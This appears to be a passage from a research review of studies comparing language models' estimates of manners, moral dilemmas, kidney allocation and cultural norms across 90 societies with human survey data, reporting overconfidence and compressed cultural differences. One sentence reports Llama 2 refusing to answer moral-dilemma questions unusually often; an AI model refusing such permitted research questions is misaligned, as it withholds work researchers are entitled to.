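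Models have an advantage over people at matching the average rating because the people were not trying to guess it. Suppose half of Americans rate an act 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so everyone is three points off, even those who know the country is split, and a model that answers 5 beats them all. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared norm is. That seems right for shouting in a lift, but less so for kissing in public, where people's own tastes also affect their ratings. The researchers suggest that a future study also ask people to predict the average.

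The models' accuracy is impressive even without the contest. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings across the 555 scenarios, and GPT-5's for 91%. Because of sampling error in the human averages, even a perfect model would miss by about a quarter of a point. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68, so it also made real mistakes. The table shows six of its ten worst estimates, alongside the other models' estimates for the same scenarios.

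| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
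| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants took "read in church" to mean reading a hymn or a prayer, while three of the models took it to mean reading a book during the service. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but it is the politest way to talk at the cinema. Films and novels may make kissing there look more acceptable than other moviegoers find it. These explanations are guesses, and the church disagreement may come more from the vague three-word description than from gaps in what the models know. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so averaging several models would not remove the mistakes.

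Errors of this size are uncommon, and some disappeared in later models. Bad judgment about situations therefore cannot be the main obstacle, at least in a society so well covered in the models' training data. The researchers warn that the result may not hold elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examines that question with data from 90 societies.

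### When a detail changes a dilemma

Rating manners is easier than deciding whether to break a moral rule, where one detail of the situation can change people's minds. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on such dilemmas from the ambiguous half of the set that Scherrer and colleagues had built. In one, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill its leader. The researchers wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes. Another described the victims' suffering, such as the hostages' screams on a recording. The third made the victims people close to the reader, so the hostages became "your family".

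They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, 86% of them from a European background. Each person saw only one version of each dilemma. People chose to break the rule more often in all three variations, by 8 percentage points when the consequences were explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the victims were family. Nearly all the models also chose to break the rule more often, typically by 5 to 15 points.

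On average, the models responded most to stated consequences and least to family ties, the reverse of the human order. Some of this difference may come from the survey, which told people to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer also found dilemmas in which added details changed people's judgments a lot but hardly changed the models'. In one, a soldier is ordered to stand down while civilians are in danger.

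The study is too small to show which models respond most like people to each dilemma. It spread 132 people over four versions, so about 33 judged each one. The margin of error for a change between two versions of a dilemma is therefore larger than the average change, and even a perfect model would correlate poorly with the measured changes. Models do respond when a morally relevant detail changes, but they have trouble weighing it and setting the right level of confidence in the result.

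### Why matching the majority can still be an error

Suppose 52% of people call an act wrong and 48% call it fine. One model gives "wrong" a probability of 99%, and another gives it 52%. Both match the majority label, so an ordinary benchmark gives them the same score. But as an estimate of the share of people who call the act wrong, the first model's answer is off by 47 points and the second's is exactly right.

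The majority label is nearly a coin toss here. About 47% of three-annotator panels will return "fine" as the majority verdict, and the confident model would then be marked wrong for the same answer. Its earlier success was mostly luck and did not justify its confidence. This overconfidence also matters to someone who asks for advice. A man who wants to know whether he may skip his cousin's wedding needs to hear that about half of his relatives will probably resent it, and a flat "that's fine" does not tell him that.

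In Sauter and Schirmer's survey, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule on 12 of the 20 dilemmas. For the GPT models and the two Claude 4.5 models, the probability of breaking the rule fell in that range on at most four dilemmas. These models usually settled on one answer, most often the one that kept the rule, and so failed to reflect how divided people were.

The researchers also scored the models with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when a model gives a low probability to an option that many people choose. A program that answered 50% to every dilemma would score 0.69, if they used the natural logarithm, as is usual. All 22 models did worse than that. The best score was 0.74, and GPT-5.1 scored 3.4. The size of the worst scores depends on how the researchers treated options that a model never chose in 60 attempts.

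To match people's judgments, a model has to be uncertain about the same dilemmas they are. Llama 2 and an early Mistral model gave middling probabilities about as often as people did. But when the researchers sorted each dilemma into "break the rule", "keep it" or "ambiguous", these models matched people on only 30% to 35% of them, about what guessing would achieve. Llama 2 also refused to answer unusually often. The researchers recorded a probability of 50% wherever a model gave no valid answer to a question format, so some of its middling probabilities may reflect refusals rather than uncertainty.

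A much larger comparison by Russo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They found that models came close to Reddit commenters when nearly all the commenters agreed. They also looked at dilemmas that split the commenters almost evenly, asking each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones and comparing the shares that called the behaviour acceptable. The GPT models' share differed from the commenters' by about 34 percentage points. At an exact split, a model that always gave the same verdict would be 50 points away. Even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

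Mixing models helped a little, but a panel of different models was still about 30 points off on the evenly split dilemmas. Asking one model to answer as people of various ages and genders did not improve on the plain GPT models overall. Russo and colleagues had more success prompting models with values that people tend to mention for each kind of dilemma, and they report that this improved the match with people by 64%.

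### Choosing who gets a kidney

Small differences between options matter most in high-stakes choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of hypothetical patients who both needed the only available kidney. The pairs and the human answers came from earlier experiments. In the simplest experiment, the patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent family members. Each model went through the same 14 pairs 60 times.

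People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. The models usually favoured the younger patient and the lighter drinker, as most people did, but some were unreliable when the patients had different numbers of dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants. It also changed its preference in 36% of the pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions.

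Another experiment compared eight kinds of patient, who were young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or in remission from cancer. The models and the 289 human participants agreed on the top two and the bottom two, but differed on how to trade one quality against another. People generally put age before drinking, but might still pass over a young patient who drank often and was in remission from cancer. Two DeepSeek models always picked the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always picked the one who drank less. A rule based on a single quality will give confident answers even in close cases, because it ignores the other qualities.

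The researchers then used pairs an earlier team had designed to divide people, along with pairs in which one patient was better in every respect. When one patient was clearly better, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and so did the models. On the divisive pairs, most models often favoured the patient whom most people had not chosen. As well as being too sure of the majority's answer, the models were sure of the minority's answer on some of these pairs.

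Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People did this fairly often, across nearly all the pairs, but the models rarely did. Relabelling the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. But people may flip a coin even when they don't find the choice close. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State University news article about the study, quotes Hosseini as suggesting that people flip "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency". A model that never flips may therefore judge correctly how close the case is but lack that reluctance.

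Training on people's decisions corrected part of the problem. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The best model's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models also began to flip coins, but usually when people had not. More than 60% of their flips came on cases where people had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in over three quarters of the cases where people had.

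One objection to all of these comparisons is that a model is a single respondent, and nobody would call it an error if a person with firm opinions gave the same answer 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a single model may answer the same kind of question for many users, so its spread of answers should resemble the public's. This reply is fair for a tool that claims to represent public opinion or that many hospitals might consult. It is weaker for a model that gives its own view and makes clear that others disagree. Such a model needs to describe the disagreement accurately, and repeated forced choices cannot show whether it does.

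### Firm answers that change with the question

If a model has good reason to be sure of a verdict, rewording the dispute without changing the facts should not change that verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 disputes posted in early 2025 on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each dispute by blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or by saying that they needed more information. The researchers had another model rewrite each dispute in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all of them kept the central conflict intact.

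The table shows how often the verdict changed. The rows on instructions come from 100 disputes that the researchers left in their original wording.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Drop a sentence or alter a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Add a hint about who is to blame | 10.8% |
| Retell the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Ask for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
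| Move the instructions to the system message | 22.5% |

The models also changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when the researchers simply asked again, so trivial edits had no more effect than repeating the question. Changes in viewpoint and instructions had a much larger effect. Moving the same text into the system message, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts even though it added nothing about the dispute. Yet GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when asked the same thing repeatedly, giving the same verdict all three times on 96% of disputes. Asking a model the same question several times can therefore make it look much surer than it is.

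The models changed their verdicts most often when blame was hardest to assign. Across the rewrites, they changed 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault, compared with 9% of verdicts against the other party. In one dispute, a man questions his anxious girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, and three of the four models at first blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

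The viewpoint results may partly reflect changes in wording, because the retellings also removed the forum's own vocabulary. A model that recognises the forum may expect its usual verdict, which favours the narrator, and the retellings would remove that cue. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also compared the models with themselves, not with people who had read the same rewrites. People's verdicts may also change with how a story is told, though probably not with where the instructions appear.

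Some of the models' decisiveness comes from being asked for a verdict. When the researchers gave the models only the dispute, 21% of the replies reached no verdict, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. These figures are rough, since another model classified the free-form replies and even human annotators agreed on the category only 66% of the time. Still, a model that gives firm verdicts in a benchmark may be more sympathetic in ordinary use. Users don't learn from either kind of reply how many people would side with them.

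Newer models each answer consistently but can disagree with one another. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 on 100 moral scenarios. Each model answered three times with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and three times with it on. With reasoning off or minimal, the five models agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21, which included torturing a suspect to find a bomb, breaking a harmless taboo and editing the genes of embryos.

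The five models split four to one on about 15 of the 21 disputed scenarios and three to two on about six, as estimated from the average of 5.4 agreeing pairs out of a possible ten. Yet no model changed its verdict across the three attempts on more than seven of the 100 scenarios. On many of the disputed scenarios, then, a user would consistently get one answer from one company's model and the opposite answer from another's.

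Reasoning did not eliminate the disagreement between models. It raised the average to 6.7 agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios, but on four of the 79 that had been unanimous, it left one model disagreeing with the rest. Madur cautions that the improvement would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. Some improvement was also likely without reasoning, because he selected the 21 scenarios after the models disagreed about them once, and some of that disagreement would disappear if they were simply asked again. His study has no human answers, so it cannot show that people disagree about the same scenarios, though philosophers certainly do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva got a similar result with four reasoning models, which still changed 19% of their verdicts when the wording or instructions changed. Sauter and Schirmer also found little difference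 when they switched reasoning on for two of their models.

### Knowing that people disagree

Most of these studies asked models to choose, whereas Strimling and colleagues asked them to predict what people think. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked both kinds of question about dilemmas over whether to report someone. The human annotators all agreed on only 61% of the cases. The models' predictions of what people would do matched the annotators' decisions well overall, but differed from the models' answers about what people should do. An overconfident verdict therefore doesn't prove that a model would fail to predict the disagreement.

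A model's confidence is a poor guide to how much people disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested this on online comments that human raters had assessed for moderation. The correlation between one model's confidence and the raters' disagreement was −0.04. The model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments, which divided the raters. When the researchers broke the judgment into smaller questions and measured how much the answers varied, the correlation with human disagreement rose to 0.60. Moderating comments differs from judging moral dilemmas, so the figures may not carry over, but they suggest that a model can hold useful information about disagreement that its confidence does not reflect.

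Overconfidence is a separate fault from ignorance of other cultures. Models show it even with European volunteers and the users of an English-language forum, whose opinions they have had every chance to learn. Correcting it would not make a model more accurate about other cultures. A model trained to predict that Americans are divided over homosexuality might predict the same for Nigeria, where people largely oppose it. And a model that accurately predicted the average opinion in every country could still give an American a one-sided answer to a question that evenly divides Americans.

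## How well do models estimate everyday norms in 90 societies?

A model that estimates American manners well may still estimate poorly how manners differ in Algeria or Japan. Testing this requires people in many societies to judge the same acts. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) provides such judgments from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 25,422 people in 90 societies. In September 2026, three members of that team, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Pontus Strimling, published *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, which compares the survey with estimates from four language models.

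### What the survey asked

The survey combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. The behaviours were arguing, bargaining, crying, eating, flirting, kissing on the mouth, laughing out loud, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, resting, shouting in anger, singing, swearing, talking and using a mobile phone. The situations were a bus, a city pavement, a funeral, a job interview, a library, the movies, a party, a public park, a restaurant and a workplace. All the situations and 12 of the behaviours came from an earlier survey that the psychologist Michele Gelfand and her colleagues ran in 33 countries between 2000 and 2003.

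Respondents rated scenarios on a six-step scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the researchers coded from −2.5 to +2.5. The scale has no middle step, so respondents could not give a neutral rating. Each person rated a random subset of the 150 scenarios. This gave a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society, though some averages rest on a single person's rating. The researchers left questions about kissing out of the Saudi survey, and questions about kissing and flirting out of the Kuwaiti one, to comply with local ethics reviews.

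Local researchers recruited the respondents through email, social media and survey companies. At least 55% were students, 58% were women, and the average age was 27, so the sample does not represent the countries' populations.

### What people agreed on, and what they didn't

People's ratings depended far more on the situation than on the society. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Eriksson gives the example of headphones, which people all over the world think are fine in the street but wrong at a funeral. According to the team's account of the project, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, ratings of different behaviours within one society also vary much more than ratings of one behaviour across societies.

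A program that ignored the country and always gave the world average for a scenario would therefore be roughly right almost everywhere in the survey. Only the smaller differences between societies can show whether a model has learned anything about particular cultures.

Those differences are still substantial. *Strict norms and perceived cultural tightness have distinct societal consequences* gives an overall strictness score for 83 of the societies. The score is the average rating across the 150 scenarios, with its sign reversed so that higher numbers mean stricter norms.

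| Society | Strictness | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | −0.44 | 356 |
| Sweden | −0.14 | 305 |
| United Kingdom | 0.07 | 210 |
| United States | 0.16 | 832 |
| China | 0.27 | 209 |
| Japan | 0.51 | 417 |
| Nigeria | 0.52 | 341 |
| Rwanda | 1.03 | 257 |
| Algeria | 1.03 | 55 |

Japan and Nigeria are almost equally strict about everyday behaviour, although Japanese people are far more accepting of homosexuality. Japan is unusual in this, because stricter societies tend to score lower on an index of freedom-of-choice values, which covers attitudes to subjects such as divorce, abortion and homosexuality (the correlation is −0.84 across the 83 societies). This makes Japan a useful test, since a model that predicted Japanese manners from Japanese opinions on homosexuality would underestimate how strict people there are.

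A single strictness score also hides differences in which behaviours a society objects to. The survey asked some respondents what someone who disapproved of a scenario would see as its main problem. Kissing at a job interview mostly raised concerns about vulgarity, laughing out loud in a library seemed inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies seemed senseless. People in very different societies largely agreed on which concern a scenario raises but weighted the concerns differently. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about behaviour that disturbs others. As a result, societies that are stricter about talking at the movies tend to be more relaxed about laughing in the park.

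These patterns are regular enough to predict. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model from the concerns each scenario raises and each society's sensitivity to them. It accounts for 88% of the variance in the 150 norms across the 90 societies. Much of that variance probably comes from differences between scenarios that people everywhere recognise, so the figure overstates how well the model predicts differences between societies. The result still suggests that those differences follow rules a language model could learn.

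### The test for the models

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the question much as Strimling and colleagues had in the American study, but named a society each time and used the survey's scale. They averaged five answers for every combination of scenario and society.

The researchers tested GPT-5 first, without predictions, and drew two hypotheses from its results. They preregistered these in April 2026, meaning that they filed the predictions and the tests before collecting the data. The first hypothesis was that models understate the differences between societies. The second was that models are better at telling which societies accept a behaviour when people tend to call that behaviour vulgar. Both hypotheses held in all three of the other models tested. Every other result in the study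 is exploratory, so some of the smaller patterns may be due to chance.

After filing the predictions, the researchers found that a software fault had saved only 15.6% of GPT-5's ratings. Restoring the rest lowered its compression ratio from 0.58 to 0.49 and raised its average cross-society correlation from 0.21 to 0.27. The error has little effect on the main conclusions, because the predictions didn't depend on GPT-5's exact figures and were confirmed using other models.

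### How close the models came

All four models were good at judging which scenarios people find acceptable. Within the average society, their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. They were too strict by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, and they exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, with estimates spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey averages.

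The models did much worse at telling societies apart. In the table, the corrected correlation allows for random error in both the survey and the models' answers. The last column gives the share of a society's respondents whose ratings were further from the average than the model's, averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression ratio | Cross-society correlation | Corrected correlation | Mean absolute error | Respondents it beat |
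|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 58% |

The compression ratios mean that the models made societies look less than half as different as the survey did. Small samples exaggerate the survey's differences because chance pushes some societies' averages up and others down. Correcting for this raised the ratios only slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. Each model's estimates for different societies were too close together in 83% to 93% of scenarios. But the same models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so they do not simply avoid extreme numbers.

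The models also mostly failed to rank the societies correctly. The cross-society correlation was below 0.30 for 49% to 66% of scenarios, and a correlation of 0.30 means the estimates account for about 9% of the variation between societies.

Some of that shortfall is noise. Splitting each society's respondents into two halves and comparing the averages suggests that about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey is sampling error, which puts the noise ceiling at a correlation of about 0.90. The models' own answers also varied from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.4 was the least consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, so correcting for noise helped it most. Claude's reliability was 0.94, so it gained little. Even after the correction, the best model is far below a perfect one.

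The two problems combine when a model estimates the norms of a particular society. Suppose people in one Asian society rate singing on a bus one point higher than the world average. Based on its average performance in Asia, GPT-5 would rate it only about 0.38 points higher for that society than GPT-5's own average for the scenario. Across the four models and four regions compared, this figure ranges from 0.17 to 0.44. Sampling error in the survey lowers these numbers a little, but the models' estimates would still understate how much local norms differ from the average.

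Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest errors of the four models and beat the most respondents, but it was the worst at ordering the societies. Its errors were small partly because it was the least strict, so its general level of strictness was closest to people's. A model can have small errors by learning the norms that people share, so error size alone doesn't measure how well it orders societies.

Even on overall error, the results are weaker than the American ones, where Strimling and colleagues found that the best models beat nearly every participant. Here the models' success varied widely by society. Claude beat 99% of respondents in one society and 17% in another, and GPT-5.4 beat only 2% in the society where it did worst.

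### Why kissing was easier than talking

The models' accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The table shows GPT-5's cross-society correlation for ten of the 15 behaviours, averaged over the ten situations. The last column gives the share of people who called the behaviour vulgar, out of those who called it vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense.

| Behaviour | Cross-society correlation | Called vulgar |
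|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Listening to headphones | 0.31 | 10% |
| Laughing out loud | 0.28 | 16% |
| Shouting in anger | 0.23 | 20% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 13% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

GPT-5 estimated fairly well which societies object to kissing, but very poorly which object to talking. Ranking the behaviours by accuracy gives nearly the same order for the other three models, which suggests that the cause is something all four share, such as their training text.

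Models order societies better on scenarios that people consider vulgar, partly because societies differ more about them. Societies differ more about kissing than about talking, for example, which leaves more for a model to get right. After accounting for how much societies differ on each scenario, the researchers still found partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 between how vulgar people consider a scenario and how well a model orders the societies. In their regression, the expected cross-society correlation is about 0.3 higher for a behaviour that 55% of people call vulgar than for one that 10% do. For people's other two concerns, models were no better on scenarios that people call inconsiderate and somewhat worse on those that people say lack sense.

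Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people write more openly about how cultures differ on vulgar behaviour, so models have more text to learn from. A traveller's guide will warn against kissing in public in a conservative country but is unlikely to explain where reading a newspaper is odd.

The survey suggests another possible reason. Whether people call something vulgar depends almost entirely on the behaviour rather than the situation. A model that has learned that people in a society disapprove of public displays of affection can therefore make a decent guess about kissing on a bus, in a park and at a party. Talking raises different concerns in different places, so the model would need to learn separately how people in that society feel about talking at the movies, in a library and on a bus. Nobody has tested this explanation, and both reasons could be true.

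The finding also rests on few behaviours. Only kissing, flirting and swearing drew many "vulgar" answers, so the comparison is largely between those three and the other twelve. The link held when the researchers repeated GPT-5's analysis 15 times, leaving out a different behaviour each time, but every repeat still included at least two of those three. A test with more kinds of vulgar behaviour, such as spitting or telling dirty jokes, would show whether models are good at judging vulgarity in general or mainly in romance and bad language.

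### Errors in richer and poorer societies

The models made smaller errors in more developed societies, as measured by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Before comparing societies, the researchers subtracted each model's average error in each society, so that a model wasn't penalized for being too strict overall. The correlation between the remaining errors and development ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across models. Gemini's remaining errors, for example, averaged 0.61 points in the West and 0.88 in Africa.

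Two features of the ratings explain most of why models make larger errors in less developed societies, so the pattern is weak evidence that models have learned more about rich countries. First, models make larger errors where norms are further from the world average, as they tend to be in less developed societies. Second, models exaggerate the contrast between good and bad behaviour, so their errors are larger in societies whose average ratings sit closer to the middle of the scale.

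As an example of the second feature, suppose a model always estimates −2.5 for the worst scenario and +2.5 for the best. If one country's survey averages for those scenarios are −2 and +2, each estimate is off by half a point. If another country's averages are −1 and +1, each is off by 1.5 points, even though the model ranks the scenarios correctly in both countries.

Once the researchers accounted for both features, development made little difference. Its effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude, while GPT-5 and Gemini remained slightly more accurate for more developed societies. The analysis cannot fully separate the causes, because a society's development and the spread of its ratings correlate at 0.71. A person in Kinshasa who asks a model about local manners still faces a larger error, whatever its statistical explanation.

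The models were also no better at estimating what sets Western societies apart. All four reproduced more of a society's departure from the world average in Asia than in the West. GPT-5 reproduced 38% of the departure in Asia and 25% in the West, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, so Asia's lead may not be real. The models' lower errors in the West seem to come mostly from Western ratings being easier to match, which models can do without having learned much about how Swedes differ from Italians.

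### Estimating how norms have changed

The researchers also used the earlier survey by Gelfand's team to test whether models could estimate how norms had changed. For the 26 societies and 120 scenarios that both surveys cover, they asked the models what people would have said twenty years earlier, around 2003, and compared the estimated change with the measured change.

Norms had changed little, but the changes for each behavior mostly went in the same direction across societies. In their main analysis of 22 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that crying had become more acceptable in every one, by 0.56 points on average. Using headphones had become more acceptable by 0.48 points, while flirting and arguing had each become less acceptable by about 0.3 points.

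The models were poor at estimating how the acceptability of behaviors had changed. Always answering "more acceptable now" would have given the right direction for 56% of scenarios. Gemini was right for 65%, and the other three models for only 46% to 52%. The correlation between estimated and measured change across scenarios was zero for GPT-5.4, about 0.23 for Claude and GPT-5, and 0.46 for Gemini. Without the ten scenarios about headphones, it fell to roughly zero for Claude, slightly below zero for GPT-5 and 0.35 for Gemini. Headphones are the easiest case because so much has been written about the spread of personal music players and smartphones. Part of the measured change may come from differences between the two groups of respondents, which no model could be expected to anticipate.

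### Could the survey be at fault?

A mismatch between models and a survey of mostly young, educated volunteers might reflect who volunteered more than errors in the models. If Nigerian students differ from other Nigerians, a model that accurately described Nigeria would disagree with the survey and score lower.

In one of several checks on the samples, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling compared answers to a few questions that also appear in nationally representative surveys. The two sources ranked societies similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for belief in God and about 0.73 for both gender equality and freedom-of-choice values. These questions are about values, not manners, so the evidence is indirect, but it shows that the samples preserve many real differences between countries. If poor sampling were the only problem, an accurate model should still have reached correlations well above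 0.40.

In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages correlated with the full sample's at 0.98. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the full sample consists largely of the same students. A better test was to ask GPT-5 about university students specifically. Its answers changed noticeably, but its cross-society correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Giving more weight to larger samples and dropping the smallest ones also made almost no difference. Asking in local languages helped a little, but neither that nor changing the wording and scale improved the models' estimates much.

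Careless answers are a harder problem. The survey included an attention check that told people to tick two particular boxes, and only 15,599 of the 25,422 respondents passed. The pass rate also varied greatly between societies. Some people who failed probably answered the other questions carefully, but others may have clicked at random, which can look like a cultural difference. Suppose people everywhere would rate kissing at a funeral −2.4. If a third of the respondents in one society click at random, their answers average about 0, and that society's average rises to −1.6. The society would seem unusually tolerant, and a model that correctly estimated −2.4 would be marked wrong. Splitting the respondents into halves doesn't fix this, because both halves include random clickers.

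This could also account for some of the development gradient, since random answers pull a society's averages towards the middle of the scale and reduce their spread. When Eriksson and colleagues reran their analysis of the survey with only the people who passed, their findings held. The comparison with the models needs the same check, but its researchers do not report one. Careless answering is unlikely to explain everything, because GPT-5 could not have reached 0.62 on kissing if the differences between societies were mainly noise. But the true compression ratio may be somewhat higher than 0.43 to 0.49.

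The samples could also understate the real differences between societies, because students who answer online surveys may be more alike across countries than older people are. If so, the models are further off than they seem.

### Which models remain untested

The four models are no longer the newest. The researchers used several later ones to help with code or writing, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but did not test them on the survey. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models.

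The results give little basis for predicting how those models would do. GPT-5.4 came out seven months after GPT-5 and was no better on most measures, but the comparison is not quite fair because GPT-5 reasoned before every answer and GPT-5.4 did not. Gemini also reasoned, and Claude did not. The two models that reasoned had higher cross-society correlations before correction, which hints that reasoning helps. After correction, though, GPT-5.4 caught up with GPT-5, so reasoning may only make answers more consistent.

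Because the survey data are public, the test would be easy to repeat, but a newer model may have seen the results during training. Confirming a better score would then require a second survey.

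## Do models capture how countries differ on moral values and disputed issues?

Besides manners, countries disagree about moral values, such as how much purity or loyalty matters, and about issues such as divorce, abortion and political violence. Researchers have tested models on these subjects with three different tasks, and the results are easy to confuse.

Someone can ask a model to estimate a country's view, such as how Nigerians feel about divorce, and a survey can supply the right answer. They can also ask for the model's own view on whether divorce can be justified. The judgments a model gives when nobody names a society are its default profile. Or they can ask for advice, perhaps as an unhappily married woman whose family thinks divorce is shameful.

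Evidence that a model has Western opinions is not evidence that it misjudges what people elsewhere think. A Swedish anthropologist may see nothing wrong with divorce and still know how Nigerians feel about it, and the same could be true of a model.

### Estimating a country's moral values

The largest test of the first task is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail and three co-authors published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. They used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries to a questionnaire on the six moral foundations. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer each question on the same five-point scale, and repeated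 every question ten times.

The models' estimates were generally too high for care and too low for purity. The models overestimated how strongly people in some Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, hold moral values overall, and underestimated this for non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. According to Dolan, the overestimates in Western countries were mainly for care and authority, while the estimates for equality and purity were too low in most countries, especially less Western ones.

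To compare countries, the researchers combined the six errors into one distance by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. A model that was half a point off on every foundation would have a distance of about 1.2. The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

The researchers also surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in non-Western populations. They did so again when the researchers switched to Curry and his colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation, with data from 63 countries. The result therefore doesn't depend on English or on one list of moral values.

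Zewail and her co-authors call these errors stereotyping. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* quotes her as saying that models portray less Western nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". But a model that makes countries look too alike could produce the same errors. Suppose Canadians average 3.0 on purity and Nigerians 4.2, and a model estimates 3.3 and 3.6. It has the countries in the right order but understates the difference between them, whereas a stereotype usually exaggerates a difference. If the model instead estimated 3.6 for Canada and 3.3 for Nigeria, it would have the order backwards, which is a more serious mistake. Both pairs of estimates are too high for Canada and too low for Nigeria, so the direction of the errors can't distinguish these cases.

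Part of the gap may also arise because people in some countries tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. This would raise their scores on all six foundations and make an accurate model's scores look too low, but it would not explain why the models' scores were too high on care and too low on purity.

Because respondents took the survey online, those in poorer countries were probably better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than most people there. If that makes them more like Westerners, the models' errors about the whole population may be larger than the study found.

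### Estimating views on disputed issues

Other studies use the World Values Survey, which asks directly about acts such as divorce and bribery. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) tested about 20 models on the survey's 19 acts in 55 countries, and on eight similar questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For models they could run themselves, they compared the probabilities each model gave to opposite sentences, as Ramezani and Xu had done. They asked OpenAI's newer chat models for a rating from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always justifiable).

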